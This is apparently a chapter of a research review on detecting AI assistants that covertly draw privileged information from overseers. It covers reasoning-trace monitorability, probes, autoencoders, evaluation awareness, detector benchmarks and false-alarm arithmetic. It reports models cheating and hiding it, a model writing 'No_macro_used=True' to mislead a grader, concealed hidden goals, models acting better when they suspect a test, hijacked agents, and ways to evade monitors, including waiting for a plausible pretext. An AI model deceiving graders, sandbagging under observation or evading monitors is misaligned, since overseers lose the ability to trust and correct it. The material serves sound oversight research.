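*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a model's reasoning trace (legibility) and whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer (coverage). It distinguishes both from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. According to the paper, monitoring works only if, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part appears in the trace in a form the monitor can read.

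Some elicitation may require very little reasoning. An agent could probably make a single leading remark without writing anything first. To plan five questions to five overseers so that the answers fit together, it would probably have to reason in writing, or at least keep notes.

Models can also do more and more without written reasoning. In tests by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 summarises these tests, from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did and that this was unintended, according to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

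OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without a reasoning trace and how well they can control what they write in one. Better pretraining improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning could increase the second. They conclude that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their traces, though they call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

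A complete reasoning trace can mislead a monitor that looks for admissions of wrongdoing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models rarely flagged their cheating in their reasoning. When the institute asked them afterwards, they described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases and often presented it as permitted. The trace of a model eliciting sensitive information might contain "Marta can share this, so I'll find out how often they check." A monitor should therefore flag the stated plan to get the information and judge for itself whether the task justifies it.

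Developers may be able to train models to write more useful traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing traces that are informative about its own output. This training made traces easier to monitor in all three models whose traces the researchers had deliberately degraded. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with ordinary traces. The method may help less with elicitation, because a trace such as "Mention that someone reads every line" can predict a message perfectly without revealing why the model sent it.

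### Linear probes

Between the words that enter a model and the words that come out, the model works with long lists of numbers called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results with a constant. A common version then converts the total, s, to a probability:

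s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each h is an activation, each w is its weight and b is the constant. With activations of 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8, and a constant of −1, the total is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. Real models have thousands of activations at each step. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that the probe separates the two groups as well as possible.

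In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments about factual questions. They used Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason. On the smallest models, the probes did no better than guessing. They were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90% on the reasoning versions.

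A monitor can have high accuracy on a balanced set of examples and still be weak. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of agents using tools. The probe for falsification had an area under the curve of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. But it detected only 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation, which are closer to what an elicitor does, detected 35.9% at the 2% setting.

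These false-positive rates are per turn. If errors were independent, an innocent 20-turn conversation would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting, and about an 18% chance at the 1% setting. Errors within a conversation probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but a company should measure the false-positive rate over whole conversations before using such a probe.

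The agents in those transcripts ran on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text. The probe therefore measured how GLM represented Gemini's behaviour, not what happened inside Gemini. The method is still useful to a company that rents a model and cannot record its activations, but it cannot reveal a purpose that left no sign in the transcript.

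### Natural language autoencoders

A probe can only detect what its developers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that describes activations in ordinary text without anyone specifying what to look for.

The tool is an autoencoder consisting of two language models, both built from the model under study. One turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the other uses only that text to reconstruct the vector as ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ, ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to carry information about h. The researchers score the reconstruction from 0, which is no better than always guessing the average vector, to 1, which is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

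This training does not reward text for being true or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so the text's ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

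The tool found reasoning that a model had not written down. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (a type of programming shortcut). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Its written output did not explain this line, but the autoencoder's text described it as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, converted both versions back into activation vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This suggests that the text reflected something that influenced the model's choice, although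 the researchers note that the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

The experiment most relevant to hidden goals used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer this, and it concealed the reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an auditor and had to find the root cause of this behavior. With the autoencoder, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But when the researchers trained an autoencoder on a later layer of the same model, its text did not mention reward models. Investigators who find no hidden goal may therefore simply have looked at the wrong layer.

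The autoencoder has no single error rate, but it makes false claims about the text the model is reading at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. It is more reliable about general themes than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Investigators can check such claims against the passage, but they cannot check a claim about the model's purpose this way. If the autoencoder's output mentioned finding out when people read the logs, that would be a reason to investigate an assistant further, for instance by replaying the conversation.

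### Models that suspect a test

A test of whether a model would elicit information is less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might behave well during an evaluation but differently once in use.

Recent models often raise the possibility themselves that they are being evaluated. In an AISI test before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. That figure comes from a single test, and a model can consider the possibility without believing it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

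Models can also suspect a test without saying so in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder on 50 randomly chosen points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if the text for any of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed awareness of a test in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. A rate based on only 50 sessions is imprecise, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers adjusted the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and the measure moved in the expected direction.

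Such suspicion matters most if it changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, examines the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. Using internal readouts, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

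A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), another LessWrong writer, added a sentence to a task's instructions saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one deliberately tempting task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also affect it more than its own suspicion does.

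Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 200 runs and never tries to elicit sensitive information in those runs. In the other eight, it tries 20% of the time. Researchers would expect 1.6 attempts, a rate of under 1%, and would have about a one in six chance of seeing none (0.8⁸ ≈ 17%). They could easily conclude that the model almost never tries to elicit information, even though it does so in a fifth of the situations it takes to be real. These assumptions are deliberately extreme, but a low rate in such a test means little unless researchers know how suspicion affects the model.

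More realistic tests should help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. Their measure of awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some differences were within the noise.

If a model tries to elicit information during a test, the attempt is informative even if the model wrote that the overseer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in such cases as important evidence, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real.

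### Topic or goal

A probe may learn to recognise a topic instead of a goal. Suppose a company trains one to distinguish 200 conversations in which an assistant has a hidden goal of learning the log-review schedule from 200 ordinary coding sessions. The first group will contain far more talk about logs, so the probe could separate the groups perfectly by detecting that topic. It would then flag honest assistants that mention logging and miss an assistant that was secretly trying to learn a password.

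The company could reduce this problem by matching the examples, as Kwon did with the birdhouse messages. Both groups of examples would discuss logs, with the same questions and similar answers, and only the assistant's goal would differ. The company should then test the probe on kinds of information that were absent from its training. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones, then removed the direction in the activations that it relied on. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that distinguished the two. Even with matched examples, a probe for elicitation might similarly be able to use many signals, and some could be side effects of how the company built the examples.

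The autoencoder's text is open to similar misreadings. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a tool that researchers had rigged to return a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The model gave the correct answer without mentioning the conflict, and the autoencoder's text referred to deception. The reference appeared only at the point where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An assistant helping to write a training course on social engineering would presumably also produce plenty of text about manipulation.

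All these methods need labelled examples, at least for testing, but there are few real cases of an AI system eliciting privileged information from its overseers. Researchers can create examples by giving assistants hidden goals, as in *Power of Words*. Those examples would suit a search for planted goals. An assistant that starts asking covert questions because a permission block stops it might have quite different internal activity, so a probe that catches every planted goal could still miss this assistant.

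## Comparing surface monitors and purpose monitors

A fair comparison would give surface monitors and purpose monitors the same conversations and vary the wording and the purpose separately. Each experiment below covers only part of this comparison, and most use simulated scammers or hijacked agents rather than an AI system questioning its overseers.

### SE-OmniGuard and ordinary detectors

The 1,350 simulated conversations from Kumarage and colleagues are useful for this comparison because their labels depend on purpose, not wording. A language model posed as a funder, journalist or recruiter, and the researchers labelled a conversation malicious if they had instructed the model to steal information, even if it got none. They labelled 900 conversations malicious and 450 benign.

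SE-OmniGuard, which combines separate judgements about strategy, personality and sensitive information, classified 81% of the test conversations correctly, compared with 68% for ConvoSentinel. SE-OmniGuard also did better on the slow trust-building conversations that are hardest for ordinary detectors to classify.

The reported scores are consistent with a test set of 300 malicious and 300 benign conversations, so we can estimate the recall and false-positive rate of every detector except ConvoSentinel, whose scores are too ambiguous.

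| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 58% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, two examples | 58% | 89% | 73% |
| ConvoSentinel | 68% | – | – |
| SE-OmniGuard | 81% | 82% | 19% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 have the same accuracy, but one flagged almost nothing and the other flagged most of the benign conversations. SE-OmniGuard's false alarms also seem to fall mostly on funders. By the same calculation, it flagged about 42 of 100 honest funders and 5 of 100 honest journalists. This may be because funders have more legitimate reasons to ask for personal and financial details. If so, an AI assistant that needs credentials for its work would also trigger false alarms.

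Judging purpose does not fully explain SE-OmniGuard's advantage. Kumarage and colleagues also gave it a description of the target's personality and a list of attack strategies, and they report no results without them. The personality description is especially helpful because the simulated target's behavior was based on the same kind of description. A company could give its monitor a list of elicitation techniques, but it would not normally have a personality profile of every engineer.

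The conversations differ in more than purpose. The malicious models had instructions to be "highly aggressive and stealthy" and never to give up, while the benign ones did not. A detector could therefore classify many conversations correctly by detecting persistence, without inferring the model's purpose.

### The same fault in different words

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, varied the wording of a scam independently of what was wrong with it. They wrote 300 conversations between a renter and a contact offering housing, using 20 settings. Each setting had a legitimate version and four versions with a single fault:

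- The contact was not who they claimed to be, or had no authority to act for the organisation.
- The contact was genuine but had no control over this particular flat.
- The available evidence did not support a claim that the renter had to rely on.
- Everything was in order except that the contact sent the renter to an unauthorised payment or upload page.

Each of these five versions came in three wordings: openly suspicious, neutral and professionally reassuring. The facts, the request and the timing of the evidence were the same in all three. Five language models read the conversations one message at a time. After each message from the contact, they chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named the fault, if any. Any choice other than "continue" counted as an intervention.

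| Model | Scams with an intervention (of 240) | Scams with the right fault named at the first intervention (of 240) | Legitimate cases with an intervention (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (24.2%) | 28 (11.7%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 (50.0%) | 107 (44.6%) | 1 (1.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 133 (55.4%) | 82 (34.2%) | 12 (20.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 (96.3%) | 195 (81.3%) | 1 (1.7%) |

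Llama intervened in 17.5% of neutrally worded scams and 32.5% of openly suspicious ones, although the faults were identical. It also intervened in a larger share of legitimate conversations than of scams, so a conversation it warned about was less likely to be a scam than one it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right fault in 81.3% of scams under every wording.

That steady 81.3% combines 179 of 180 scams of three types, where Claude named the right fault, with only 16 of 60 where a genuine contact had no control over the flat. In one such case, the staff directory confirmed that the contact worked for the company, but another record assigned the flat to a different team. An AI assistant that asks for something outside its assignment is similar, because it really is the company's assistant and the only doubt is whether it is entitled to what it asks for.

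The experiment tests whether a model can check authority and evidence, but not whether it can recognise intent. The defending models could see public records that contradicted or failed to support the contact's claims. In the cases with too little evidence, the contact might have been honest. A staff directory would not have exposed Marta's coding assistant when it got her to reveal the review rate. The result for Claude still matters because it shows that a monitor's verdict need not depend on how suspicious a message sounds.

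### The same words with a different purpose

A harder test for a purpose monitor changes the purpose while keeping the wording fixed. For *Calling the Bluff*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 pairs of dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English, with an identical last message in each pair. The earlier messages showed the speaker reporting or opposing something harmful in one dialogue, and endorsing it or recruiting people for it in the other.

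None of the tested classifiers judged both dialogues correctly in more than 2 of the 60 pairs. Deciding each dialogue by a coin toss would get about 15 pairs right. The classifiers also flagged 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues. These were small models that the researchers had trained, and nobody independently checked the labels, so the results are weak evidence about current general-purpose models. But they show that a classifier can receive the whole conversation and still make almost no correct use of the context.

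Kwon used the same design for the birdhouse messages. Ebead and colleagues varied whether a situation called for the information and whether the asker was entitled to it. Neither experiment tested a monitor on a sender who was hiding a purpose.

A language model may stick to its usual verdict even when the context settles the question. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their usual assumptions. A company that gives a monitor the assistant's task description should therefore check that changing the description changes the verdict.

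The opposite test, with the purpose fixed and the wording varied, gives clearer results. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests to a chatbot in three versions, from indirect to blunt. All four text monitors flagged more of the blunt versions. Llama Guard 3's flagging rate rose from 15% to 94%, while that of gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy, rose only from 59% to 76%.

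A monitor can also learn to rely less on wording. Karne retrained one of the other text monitors on all three versions of each request, together with harmless requests that varied in the same way. The monitor's recall on requests that the chatbot would have answered rose from 24% to 89%.

### A direct comparison on hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of monitor directly. The agents in the study read instructions planted by an outsider, as in the attacks that Radware demonstrated. The detectors examined a record of each agent's actions after it had finished.

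One detector learned which words and phrases marked a hijacked session. Its area under the curve was 0.999 on AgentDrift, the set of sessions it had trained on, but 0.520 on a different set, AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. Detectors that used the agent's tools and behaviour also fell to between 0.47 and 0.51.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. Without training on either dataset, it scored 0.930 on AgentDojo but only 0.856 on AgentDrift, where the word-based detector scored much higher. A surface monitor may therefore be the better choice for a company that faces attacks that all look alike, but it can fail completely when the attacks change.

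The word-based detector succeeded largely because of how the examples in each dataset were produced. In AgentDojo, five fixed strings of attack text appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones. A version of the detector trained on AgentDojo could score 0.996 there by matching these strings, without learning anything about hijacking.

Abbasi and colleagues caution that their design cannot prove that AlignmentCheck transferred because it judges purpose. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo, which may have made the result look better than it would elsewhere. Hijacking is also easier to detect than elicitation in one respect, because a hijacked agent has to take an action, such as sending an email or moving money, while an elicitor only has to make conversation.

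### When attempts are rare

Good scores on a test can still mean mostly false alarms in use. The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F:

share of alarms that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Nobody has measured how often elicitation attempts occur, but suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations contains one. A million conversations would then include 100 attempts. A monitor with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 96.3% recall and 1.7% false-positive rate would catch about 96 of them and raise about 17,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 178 would be real.

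If 1 conversation in 100 contained an attempt, 36% of the alarms would be real. At 1 in 1,000, the share would be 5%.

The 1.7% is very uncertain because it is one case in 60. Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 5%, calculated by repeatedly resampling the 20 settings. An exact binomial interval, which treats the 60 cases as independent, runs from 0.04% to 8.9%. The table keeps recall at 96.3% and the base rate at 1 in 10,000.

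| False-positive rate | Where it comes from | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Low end of the exact interval | 420 | 19% |
| 1.7% | 1 of 60 housing cases | 17,000 | 0.6% |
| 5% | High end of the interval from Xu and colleagues | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 8.9% | High end of the exact interval | 89,000 | 0.1% |
| 85% | 17 of 20 job-search cases | 850,000 | 0.01% |

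The last row comes from a smaller test in which Xu and colleagues applied the same method to conversations about job offers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still intervened in nearly all the scams, but it also intervened in 17 of 20 legitimate cases. Because the false-positive rate was 1.7% for housing and 85% for job offers, a company cannot use these results to predict the rate for conversations about servers.

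For half the alarms to be real at this base rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,400 innocent conversations. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need to see no false alarms in about 31,000 innocent conversations.

Many published tests understate the problem of false alarms because they contain far more attacks than a company would meet. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that at least 97% of alarms were correct in a test where 87% of runs were failures. It calculates that if 1% of runs failed, only 6% of one detector's alarms would be correct. It recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts staff can handle.

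AlignmentCheck has the same difficulty at a much higher base rate. If outsiders had hijacked 2% of sessions, between 5% and 32% of its alarms would be real, depending on the set of sessions and the language model running it. In the same study, 12% of a simpler detector's alarms were real when the innocent sessions were ordinary, but only 4% when they were deliberately confusing. For an elicitation monitor, the confusing cases would be honest requests for credentials and approvals.

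False alarms also add up over long conversations, as with the linear probes. The housing conversations had at most five checkpoints, while an engineer may exchange 100 messages with an assistant in a day. If errors were independent, a 1.7% chance of a false alarm over five messages would become 29% over 100. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for agents about to leak information, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless steps. The probe flagged at least one step in 59% of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak anything. Independent errors would have produced 69%, so the clustering of errors lowered the rate only a little.

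### Adding another monitor

A company could send every alarm to a second monitor and alert a person only if both flag the conversation. Suppose both monitors have 96.3% recall and a 1.7% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, the second check keeps about 93 of the 96 catches but only 290 of the 17,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in four is real.

Two monitors that make the same mistakes help much less. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a way to represent this, in which each monitor j has a hidden score:

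Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

U is a random number that represents a factor all the monitors share, such as how misleading a conversation is, and ξ_j is a random number specific to monitor j. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A monitor makes an error when its score falls below a threshold, and that threshold sets its individual error rate. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the monitors always err together. The table applies this model to both missed attempts and false alarms.

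| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Attempts caught (of 100) | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 290 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 2,700 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 94 | 7,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 96 | 17,000 | 0.6% |

Even a moderate correlation between the two monitors' errors removes most of the benefit of combining them, because the few innocent conversations that one monitor wrongly flags are also the ones the other is most likely to flag.

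Monitors often share errors. Karne compared seven, including three that read the chatbot's internal activity instead of its text. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Karne also looked at 344 requests that the chatbot refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best single monitor let 153 of these through, while all seven together let 184 through.

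*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different task, recognising synthetic images offered as legal evidence. The four models tested all missed the same 38.8% of the images, whereas if their errors had been independent, all four would have missed only 9.9%. The paper concludes that combining models does not replace a human reviewer, who makes different errors.

Those two results are about missed cases, but the main problem in the table is shared false alarms, for which the evidence is more encouraging. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of an attack and produced 37 different false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. However, a log contains many items that a model could wrongly flag, so two models are less likely to raise the same false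 alarm than when each gives a yes-or-no verdict on the same conversation.

The additional check should use different evidence where possible, because two language models reading the same transcript may both wrongly flag a clumsy but innocent question. Replaying the conversation with the answer already given to the assistant, or searching the pooled log for related questions to other overseers, is less likely to repeat the mistake. These checks could still make the same errors, so the company would have to measure how often they are wrong together.

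A company could instead alert someone if either monitor flags a conversation. If the monitors' errors are independent, this would catch nearly all of the 100 attempts but raise about 34,000 false alarms. This approach makes sense only if responding to an alarm takes little effort, such as automatically issuing a temporary token in place of a password.

### Cost, delay and privacy

A word list takes almost no compute to run, while a purpose monitor needs at least one call to a language model. Checking each housing conversation live took about five calls, compared with one for a finished transcript. SE-OmniGuard reduces the compute needed by using small models for most of the analysis.

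Staff time may well cost more than computing. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, the 17,100 alarms that a single monitor raises per million conversations would take 2,850 hours to review, while the roughly 380 from two independent monitors would take 64 hours.

Checking a transcript afterwards takes less compute than checking live, but it comes too late to prevent a disclosure. It may also catch less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96% of the housing scams when it read them message by message, but in about 73% when it read the finished transcript. Xu and colleagues warn that the two procedures differ in several ways, and the live one gave the model up to five chances to intervene. Extra chances can also produce more false alarms, and in the job-search test, four of the five models raised more of them when they worked live.

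A company could compromise by delaying only some messages. A surface monitor would hold back any message that asks for a credential or an approval until a purpose monitor had checked it, and let everything else through. This would not stop the remarks that led Marta to reveal the review rate, so the company would still need to check conversations afterward.

Both kinds of monitor read what staff write, but a purpose monitor usually needs more of it and has to keep it longer. A surface monitor that uses a word list can check each message and then discard it. To judge whether an AI's questions to five people serve a common purpose, a purpose monitor needs a stored record of all five conversations, which may also contain complaints about a manager or remarks about somebody's debts.

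False alarms intrude on privacy if a person reviews each one. At a 1.7% rate, reviewers would read 17,000 innocent conversations per million, so adding an independent check would protect staff as well as save time.

Another option is to limit what the monitor reads. AlignmentCheck received the user's request and the agent's actions but none of the material the agent had read, and it still detected most hijacked sessions. An elicitation monitor could similarly read the assignment and the assistant's messages but not the overseers' replies. It would then miss what staff had disclosed, unless other software flagged disclosures of privileged information in the replies and passed on only those passages.

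### Elicitors that adapt

An elicitor can usually change its wording without losing anything. Abbasi and colleagues altered one superficial property of the text the outsider had planted, and one trained detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on the agents. Karne's softer versions also got past many monitors, although nobody had designed them to evade a particular one.

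Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on the reassuring versions of the scams suggest that a purpose monitor is harder to evade with wording alone. But the contacts in those conversations followed a fixed script and never reacted to a warning. The attackers that Kumarage and colleagues simulated adapted to the target but not to the detector, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers could change their strategies to evade SE-OmniGuard. In related work, only one of the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed included attackers that adapted to the defence.

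An AI system seeking sensitive information can still evade a purpose monitor by waiting for a task that makes its question plausible. Waiting restricts the system more than rewording the question does, because it limits what the system can learn and when.
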